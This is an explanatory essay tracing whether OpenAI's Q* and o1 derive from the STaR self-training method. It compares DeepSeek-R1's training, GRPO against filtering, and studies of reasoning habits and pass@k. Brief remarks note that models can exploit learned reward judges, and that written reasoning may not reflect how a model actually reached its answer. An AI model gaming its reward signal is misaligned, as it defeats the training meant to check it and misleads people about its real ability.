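The three names belong to one project, then, but ten months passed between the first reports of Q* and the release of o1. OpenAI may have changed its methods in that time, so a remark about Strawberry in 2024 may not describe Q* as it was in 2023.

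### Guesses from the name

The first theories about Q* drew mostly on its name. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function estimates how much reward to expect from an action in a given situation, and Q* usually denotes the best possible Q-function. A* is a classic algorithm for finding a path through a graph. Lambert (2023), in *The Q*, hypothesis*, interpreted the name as a combination of Q-values and A*, a first guess he had labelled a "tin hat theory".

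In his fuller proposal, a language model would write a branching tree of reasoning steps instead of a single chain, and a process reward model would score each step separately. OpenAI would then use the scored steps for offline reinforcement learning, which trains on stored text without requiring the model to write more as it learns. Scoring steps on an enormous scale would explain the "vast computing resources" in the Reuters report. Little of this resembles STaR, which has no tree and checks only the final answer.

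Other well-known guesses were similar. According to The Decoder, Jim Fan of Nvidia suggested that Q* combined language models with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project* suggested a search like AlphaGo's, partly because DeepMind had used the letter Q in its papers on Atari games and Go. It also quoted Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who thought Q* was an attempt at planning. He cited OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, who had built leading programs for poker and the board game Diplomacy. These were educated guesses based on public facts, though Lambert also drew on industry rumours.

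The name can also be read as "Q" plus "STaR", which seems to fit Quiet-STaR. However, Zelikman and colleagues published Quiet-STaR in March 2024, four months after the press had reported the name Q*. OpenAI could have borrowed from it only if it knew of the work before publication, and neither Reuters report mentions that. If the names are connected, "Quiet-STaR" could just as well be a play on "Q*". The method is also a poor match, because Reuters' source described a system that did very well on grade-school mathematics, while Quiet-STaR's model was still weak at it even with hidden thoughts.

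The original STaR paper was old enough to have inspired the name Q*, but that would not explain the Q. OpenAI's next code name, "Strawberry", shows how this sort of reasoning can mislead. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown said that people had linked the name to a popular question that language models got wrong, which asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The match was a coincidence. As far as Lightman could tell, the team needed a code name and someone in the room was eating a box of strawberries.

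### One unnamed source and Noah Goodman

The most direct evidence for a link is a sentence in the 2024 Reuters report, which cites a source "with knowledge of the matter" as saying that Strawberry had "similarities" to STaR. Reuters did not specify the similarities or say whether the source had worked on the training. The internal document its reporters consulted could not confirm the comparison, because it described what OpenAI wanted Strawberry to do, not how it worked. Reuters also learned that the method was a closely guarded secret even within OpenAI, so the source could have known a lot about the project but very little about its algorithm.

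The source deserves some credit. Most public guesses at the time of the first Q* reports involved tree search, whereas STaR trains a model on its own reasoning, and OpenAI later confirmed that o1's training worked on the model's chain of thought. But "similarities" describes only a technical resemblance, which could exist even if nobody on the project had read the STaR paper and would apply equally to ReST-EM or rejection sampling fine-tuning.

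In the same article, Goodman told Reuters that STaR lets a model "bootstrap" itself by creating its own training data and that, in theory, this could take language models beyond human-level intelligence. He called the prospect "both exciting and terrifying". Reuters stated that he had no affiliation with OpenAI and was not familiar with Strawberry, so his comments about STaR's potential are not evidence of what OpenAI did.

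He went a little further at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 1 October 2024, less than three weeks after o1 came out. His host, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, told the audience that nobody quite knew what was going on at OpenAI. But Tenenbaum saw "good reason to think", without explaining why, that the company had been scaling up ideas closely related to Goodman's.

During the talk, a listener asked whether a model that had learned to reason on one task, such as CommonsenseQA, could also reason on another, such as the number game 24. Goodman answered that his laboratory had roughly eight GPUs, the chips used to train such models, but that his friends in San Francisco had about 6 million. "They tried this," he said, and it seemed to generalize. He added that anyone who talked to o1 would have stronger evidence.

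The remark suggests that Goodman, who was well qualified to judge, saw o1 as a relative of his group's work, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's method. "This" might refer to STaR, to reinforcement learning on chains of thought in general, or to the experiment the listener had asked about, training on one task and testing on another. Goodman did not say whether his friends had told him anything or whether he was inferring the link from the finished model, and the number of GPUs was clearly a joke. STaR was also not the only work from his group that might be related to o1. Earlier in the talk, he had said that language models did not backtrack when they reasoned until o1 did, and the work he presented on backtracking was Stream of Search.

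### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI gave little detail when it announced o1. It mainly said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that the training was data-efficient. In the Sequoia interview, Akkaya likewise said that reinforcement learning had taught the o1 models to think.

The disclosure closest to STaR is a remark in a video about o1's development, which Rush and Ritter reproduce in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*. The speaker describes an "Aha!" moment when the team saw that a model could do better by generating and refining its own chains of thought through reinforcement learning than by learning from chains that people had written. STaR was also meant to avoid the need for handwritten rationales, and Singh and colleagues' comparison with human solutions had already suggested that training on a model's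 own solutions could work better. But this finding applies to PPO as well as to STaR's filter, since both train a model on its own reasoning, and OpenAI did not say which algorithm it used.

Rush and Ritter, of Cornell University and the company Hugging Face, tried to narrow down the possibilities. They inferred from the announcement that the reward came from problems with checkable answers, that o1 did its extra thinking in the text it wrote, and that the set of training problems was limited. They then weighed four candidate methods.

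| Candidate | Procedure | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample several chains of thought, keep the successful ones, train on them | Very simple and scalable; good results in past work | No evidence that the model learns to correct itself or plan; inefficient search |
| Process rewards | Guide the model while it reasons, then train on the successful chains | Guidance at intermediate steps works | May not be enough for planning; the guide and the model must become one |
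| Search, as in AlphaZero | Explore many paths with a guided search, then train both the guide and the model | Major successes in games; can absorb more computation in training | Costly and complex; comments from OpenAI and rumours pointed elsewhere |
| Learning to correct | Start from failed reasoning, find a successful correction, train on the whole sequence | The model learns to correct itself and plan | Complex training; limited evidence |

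Rush and Ritter list STaR in the first group, guess and check, with five other methods, including a self-training technique from 1995 and two from OpenAI papers of 2021. Even if guess and check were the right answer, it would not single out STaR.

Their main objection to this group was that nobody had shown it could produce the self-correction seen in o1's reasoning. Brown's account weakens this objection. He said the team had long discussed how to get a model to backtrack and notice its mistakes. When they eventually tried simply letting it think for longer, "at least as a baseline", these abilities appeared almost by themselves. He called the approach clean and scalable. A simple training method may therefore have been enough, once OpenAI applied it to a strong model and gave it time to think.

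His account also makes an elaborate search less likely. After the release, Lambert gave his revised view in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, which was that Q* had been a tree search that produced good reasoning for training. He guessed that o1 itself wrote several candidates for each step and rated them before continuing. He acknowledged that an OpenAI representative had called o1 a model and "not a system", but suspected that this description was incomplete.

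One disclosed result separates o1 from the published versions of STaR. According to OpenAI, o1 kept improving as the company put more computation into reinforcement learning, whereas STaR and ReST-EM had levelled off within a few rounds. OpenAI must have found a way past this plateau, whether through harder problems, better exploration, a different algorithm or a stronger starting model. Asked whether changes in the training data could explain the improvement, Parascandolo replied that the same data would not have worked as well without the new algorithm.

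The survey is also less independent of Goodman than it looks. Rush and Ritter based it on published papers, rumours from social media and conversations with experts, and they thank Goodman, Gandhi and Lambert, among others. Its inclusion of STaR and Stream of Search as candidates shows that specialists found them plausible, but does not corroborate Goodman's remark at MIT.

### OpenAI's own line of work

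OpenAI's work on mathematical reasoning predates STaR. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI researchers created GSM8K in 2021 and had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and a verifier pick the best. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times larger working alone. STaR used GSM8K as one of its tests, so on this point the documented influence runs from OpenAI to Stanford. In 2023 OpenAI began grading individual steps, and people it hired judged 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions.

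OpenAI's list of o1 contributors includes seven of the 2021 paper's twelve authors and five of the 2023 paper's ten. Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju, Hunter Lightman and Ilya Sutskever are among the "foundational contributors". This overlap shows that staff and interests carried over to o1, but not where its algorithm came from, since a verifier that chooses among finished answers does not by itself teach the model to reason better.

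OpenAI had a closer precedent in its own 2020 paper on GPT-f, which Sutskever co-wrote. The paper predates STaR and describes a language model learning from its verified successes. Even if o1 grew out of a loop like STaR's, OpenAI did not need to get the idea from Stanford.

The researchers' own recollections suggest other origins too. Parascandolo joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning, and in the October 2024 talk he showed slides from that year. In one example, GPT-3 was asked for the total weight of potatoes sold by a shop that sells 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilograms. It answered 46 kilograms, but when he asked it to think first, it worked through the steps and got 322. The method was unreliable and could not sustain long reasoning, and there was little text to learn from because people rarely write down their inner monologue. He said many researchers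 hoped that a model could develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning. His slides show prompting in 2021 but no training, so they are evidence that OpenAI shared STaR's starting point but not that it already had the solution.

Brown, who had previously worked on AI for games, wanted language models to benefit from thinking time as AlphaGo did. AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and played noticeably worse than top humans if it had to move instantly. Brown described years of research at OpenAI, much of which had failed. Lightman, who had spent most of his two and a half years there on mathematics, recalled that the team had built several specialized systems before the o1 method outperformed them all.

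Unlike Goodman and the outside analysts, Brown, Lightman and Parascandolo knew how o1 worked. But they were speaking for a company that hid o1's full chain of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons. El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo did not mention STaR in their talk, but the talk was public and only outlined the method, so the omission is weak evidence against a link.

None of STaR's four authors is on the contributor list, and Zelikman's later work on commercial reasoning models was at xAI, a competitor. But the list includes researchers whose earlier work STaR drew on. Jason Wei, another foundational contributor, was first author of Google's 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting. David Dohan co-wrote the "scratchpad" paper that, according to Goodman, inspired the written working in STaR's addition experiments. Some of the resemblance between STaR and o1 may come from these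 shared sources.

The list is good evidence against a link through shared staff. It does not rule out influence through reading or conversation, because it names the people who worked on o1 and not the sources of their ideas. STaR had been public for two and a half years when OpenAI released o1, so a team working on mathematical reasoning could have adopted the method without hiring any of its inventors.

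## DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 and the tests of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI kept o1's training secret, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of similar strength and explained its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which allows a direct comparison with STaR. One AI researcher said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that the model had been "quite influential" among researchers in the field. In the following months, several groups used small open models to test which parts of such training matter.

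### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. It used only reinforcement learning, with no worked examples of reasoning. In a short prompt, DeepSeek told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own tags. Fixed rules determined the reward. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming, a compiler ran the code on test cases. The model also received a reward for following the format. DeepSeek did not use neural networks to judge the answers, because a model can learn to exploit their errors during long training.

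Apart from the format reward, this is the outcome reward implicit in STaR. Over thousands of training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It also began to re-examine earlier steps and try other approaches, though neither was directly rewarded.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek made a more usable model, R1, by going back to the base model and training it in four stages.

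1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long reasoning examples. To make them, it sampled answers from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, and had human annotators and another model, DeepSeek-V3, improve the style.
2. The model went through reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. The resulting model wrote several answers to each of a large set of questions, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added some 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set.
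4. A last round of reinforcement learning combined the rule-based rewards with reward models that reflect human preferences.

Stage 3 comes closest to STaR. The model wrote its own reasoning, DeepSeek kept the samples whose final answers passed a check, and training restarted from the original pretrained model. But DeepSeek did this once instead of in a loop, and gave the model no hints on questions it had failed. It also removed answers with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. More importantly, the model that wrote the samples had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning, whereas all of STaR's improvement comes from filtering.

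Results on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, suggest that fine-tuning on the filtered samples preserved the gains from reinforcement learning and added a little on hard problems. Accuracy on those problems was 23.2% after stage 1, 30.4% after stage 2, 33.2% after stage 3 and 34.4% at the end. On medium problems, it barely changed in stage 3, from 81.8% to 81.4%. Stage 3 started again from the base model, so fine-tuning alone had brought that model to roughly the level of the one that generated most of its training data.

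The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller models on the same 800,000 examples. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from the output of a stronger one. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6% on AIME this way, but only 47.0% when DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it directly. Training on filtered reasoning can evidently work well when the reasoning comes from a stronger model, but the model being trained is then not teaching itself, as it does in STaR.

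DeepSeek also tried two of the ingredients that outsiders had proposed for Q*, and abandoned both. Reward models for individual steps took a lot of resources to train, and the model being trained could exploit them. Tree search faced too many possible continuations of a text, and the value model meant to guide it was hard to train. DeepSeek's work showed that a model could match o1 on AIME without either method, though OpenAI may still have used them.

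The January 2025 version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper does not list STaR among its references. The longer January 2026 version cites it in an appendix on related work, alongside the methods of Yuan and colleagues and Singh and colleagues, and cites Quiet-STaR separately. DeepSeek presents STaR there as related work, but does not say that R1 grew out of it. It says its work differs by applying outcome-based reinforcement learning directly to a base model. That contrast fits Yuan and colleagues, who began with human-written solutions, better than it fits STaR, which also started from a pretrained model and checked only the answer.

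### Eight answers to one question

The remaining technical difference lies mostly in GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning. GRPO does without PPO's value network, which is typically as large as the model itself. Instead, the model answers each question several times and GRPO compares the answers with one another. If $r_1, \dots, r_G$ are the rewards for a group of $G$ answers, answer $i$ gets the advantage

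$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A filter like STaR's trains on the two correct answers with a weight of 1 and ignores the other six. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets a weight of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The same calculation for other numbers of correct answers gives the following weights.

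| Correct answers out of eight | Filter, each correct answer | GRPO, each correct answer | GRPO, each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to train on | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none |

If all eight answers are correct, the filter still trains the model on every one, while under GRPO the model learns nothing because no answer beats the average. GRPO also partly corrects the bias towards easy questions that Phan and colleagues had found in STaR. With the filter, a question the model solves seven times out of eight has seven times the weight of one it solves once. With GRPO, the correct answers to the two questions have the same total weight, about 2.65. If all eight answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from either the filter or GRPO. STaR used rationalization for that case,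 and GRPO has no equivalent.

The two methods can still be seen as related. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats this kind of filtering as a special case of Reinforce, the basic policy gradient algorithm, with a reward of 1 or 0. The STaR paper had already described its own gradient in much the same way. V-STaR had already used wrong answers, but only to train a separate verifier, whereas GRPO uses them to train the model that generated them.

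The training of R1-Zero differed from STaR in several other ways:

| | STaR | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion parameters |
| Answers per question | One, always the most probable tokens | A group of random samples |
| After each update | Return to the original model | Continue from the latest model |
| Amount of training | A few rounds, or 16 on addition | Thousands of steps |
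| Length of reasoning | Usually a few sentences | Hundreds, later thousands, of tokens |

GRPO continues training from the latest model, so it needs another way to stop the model from drifting too far. It limits how much one batch of answers can change the model's probabilities, and it penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model.

### Filtering against GRPO

R1 changed all these things at once, so its success cannot show which of them mattered. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that GRPO became the default in many open projects, often without any stated reason. They compared it with RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a form of rejection sampling fine-tuning. Unlike STaR, RAFT continues from the latest model, draws random samples and has no rationalization. Because GRPO and RAFT both update the model online, the comparison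 isolates the effect of what GRPO does with its samples and does not test the effect of online updates.

Xiong and colleagues trained two small models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems, with four answers per problem. They also tested RAFT++, which adds limits on each update like those in PPO and GRPO. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
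|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Filtering with limits on the updates came within a point of GRPO on both models, so GRPO's use of wrong answers added very little in this experiment. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed down after about 100 iterations and then fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, had dropped quickly, because training only on successes concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Wrong answers seem to help by slowing this loss of variety. A looser upper limit on the updates also kept the entropy of RAFT++ higher and improved its later results, so using wrong answers may not be the only way to preserve variety.

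Xiong and colleagues then took plain Reinforce, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and added parts of GRPO one at a time. The largest gain came from dropping questions to which every answer was wrong, while dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. They concluded that GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores questions with only wrong answers. STaR's filter had done the same since 2022. But this explanation is incomplete, because subtracting the average reward also cancels the effect of such questions, yet the variant that did this was no better than plain Reinforce.

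### What the model needs beforehand

If a simple filter does nearly as well as GRPO, the plateau that STaR and its successors reached between 2022 and 2024 needs another explanation. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, including Goodman, looked for one in the starting model. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), subtitled "Four Habits of Highly Effective STaRs", they trained two models of about 3 billion parameters with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, the number game used in Stream of Search. Both models started at a similarly low level, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen 2.5 solved about 60% of the problems and Llama 3.2 about 30%.

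The four habits are checking intermediate results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all of them more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. To test whether this was why Qwen improved more, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, and fine-tuned the models on these before reinforcement learning. Llama then improved as much as Qwen. Filler text of the same length had no such effect, so the benefit did not come from longer answers alone.

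Llama improved just as much when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they displayed the habits. STaR selects its training text by whether the answer is correct, but the correctness of these initial examples made no difference. The check on answers was still needed, since the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded only success. This training strengthened backtracking and checking, and it weakened the other two habits when the examples had contained all four. But reinforcement learning can only amplify what a model already does in some of its successful attempts. Gandhi and colleagues also had Llama continue its pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for these habits, and it again caught up with Qwen.

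Countdown rewards trial and error more than most tasks do, so the particular habits may matter less elsewhere. There is better evidence that the results depend on the starting model. DeepSeek's first attempts, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion one, brought no meaningful gains on AIME, and the responses grew longer only by becoming repetitive, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Larger models improved, but so did Qwen2-Math, which also has 7 billion parameters. It reached 22.3% on AIME after about 10,000 updates, while the version that its developers had tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9%. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math because it came out before o1 and so could not have picked up o1's style of reasoning from its training data.

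GPT-J may therefore have been a poor candidate for long reasoning whatever the algorithm, though nobody in these studies tested it.

### New abilities or better odds

Reinforcing a model's own successes might make it more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. Havrilla and colleagues suspected this in 2024. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on a wider range of models and tasks in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Large values of $k$ thus reveal solutions that a model can produce but rarely does.

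The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with a single attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The model had become better at problems it could already solve, but no longer solved some that it used to solve occasionally.

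The choice of algorithm hardly mattered here either. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, by measuring how far the trained model's single-attempt accuracy fell below its base model's accuracy with 256 attempts. On new problems of the same kind, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. A Qwen model distilled from R1's output, however, stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because R1 supplied reasoning that the base model would not have produced.

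Yue and colleagues also claim that all the reasoning of the trained models already exists in their base models, which goes further than their evidence. The claim rests partly on a test showing that a base model assigns high probability to the trained model's responses, and they ran that test on only two AIME problems. Pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, also does not measure usefulness. Someone who needs one answer gains a lot from a model that is right 42% of the time instead of 26%, and a correct solution among 256 attempts is of little help unless something can identify it.

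Researchers still dispute whether the limit is permanent. Yue and colleagues attribute it to poor exploration and leave open whether more training would overcome it. Increasing the number of answers per question from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still did better in the end. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) claims in its title that training organized as a curriculum can overcome the limit. The work on habits suggests another way around it, by changing what the model can do before reinforcement learning begins. The 2025 experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

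STaR's rationalization was an early attempt at the same problem, although with GPT-J it supplied almost nothing on GSM8K.

### Zelikman at xAI

The clearest personal link between STaR and a commercial reasoning model is Zelikman's work at xAI, which makes the Grok models, from March 2024 to September 2025. On his homepage, he describes himself as a key contributor to "kicking off and scaling reinforcement learning for reasoning" in Grok 3 Thinking. He also says he played a key part in building the infrastructure and training recipe for Grok 4's agent reinforcement learning, which trains a model for tasks that involve taking actions as well as writing answers.

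This is his own account, and "key contributor" does not specify how much his colleagues did. Still, it shows that the inventor of STaR helped train a later reasoning model, which is a far more direct link than any between STaR's authors and o1. He does not say which algorithm xAI used, and his own methods had already changed by the time he arrived. Quiet-STaR, from the same month, used a policy gradient instead of a filter.

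In September 2025 Zelikman co-founded humans&, where he is chief executive. He writes that models can understand and empower people "instead of replacing or automating them away". This aim moves him away from the kind of problem STaR and R1 learned on, because a program cannot easily check whether a model understands a person.

### The reasoning behind a right answer

STaR's filter admitted lucky guesses, and an outcome reward still does. The written reasoning may be unsound, or it may be sound but not reflect how the model reached its answer. Yue and colleagues checked by hand for unsound reasoning. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could still solve, they found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the trained one. On hard AIME problems the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Most of these successes were therefore not pure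 luck, but a problem passed the check even if only one of its correct answers had valid reasoning. The check also cannot show whether the model used that reasoning to reach its answer, and two other observations are reasons for caution. As Qwen got better at Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues saw it stop writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and try one combination after another without putting its checks into words. R1's habit of thinking aloud in the first person came partly from examples that DeepSeek had rewritten to suit its users. The 2026 version of *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this style may win more trust than it deserves, because it mostly reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers.
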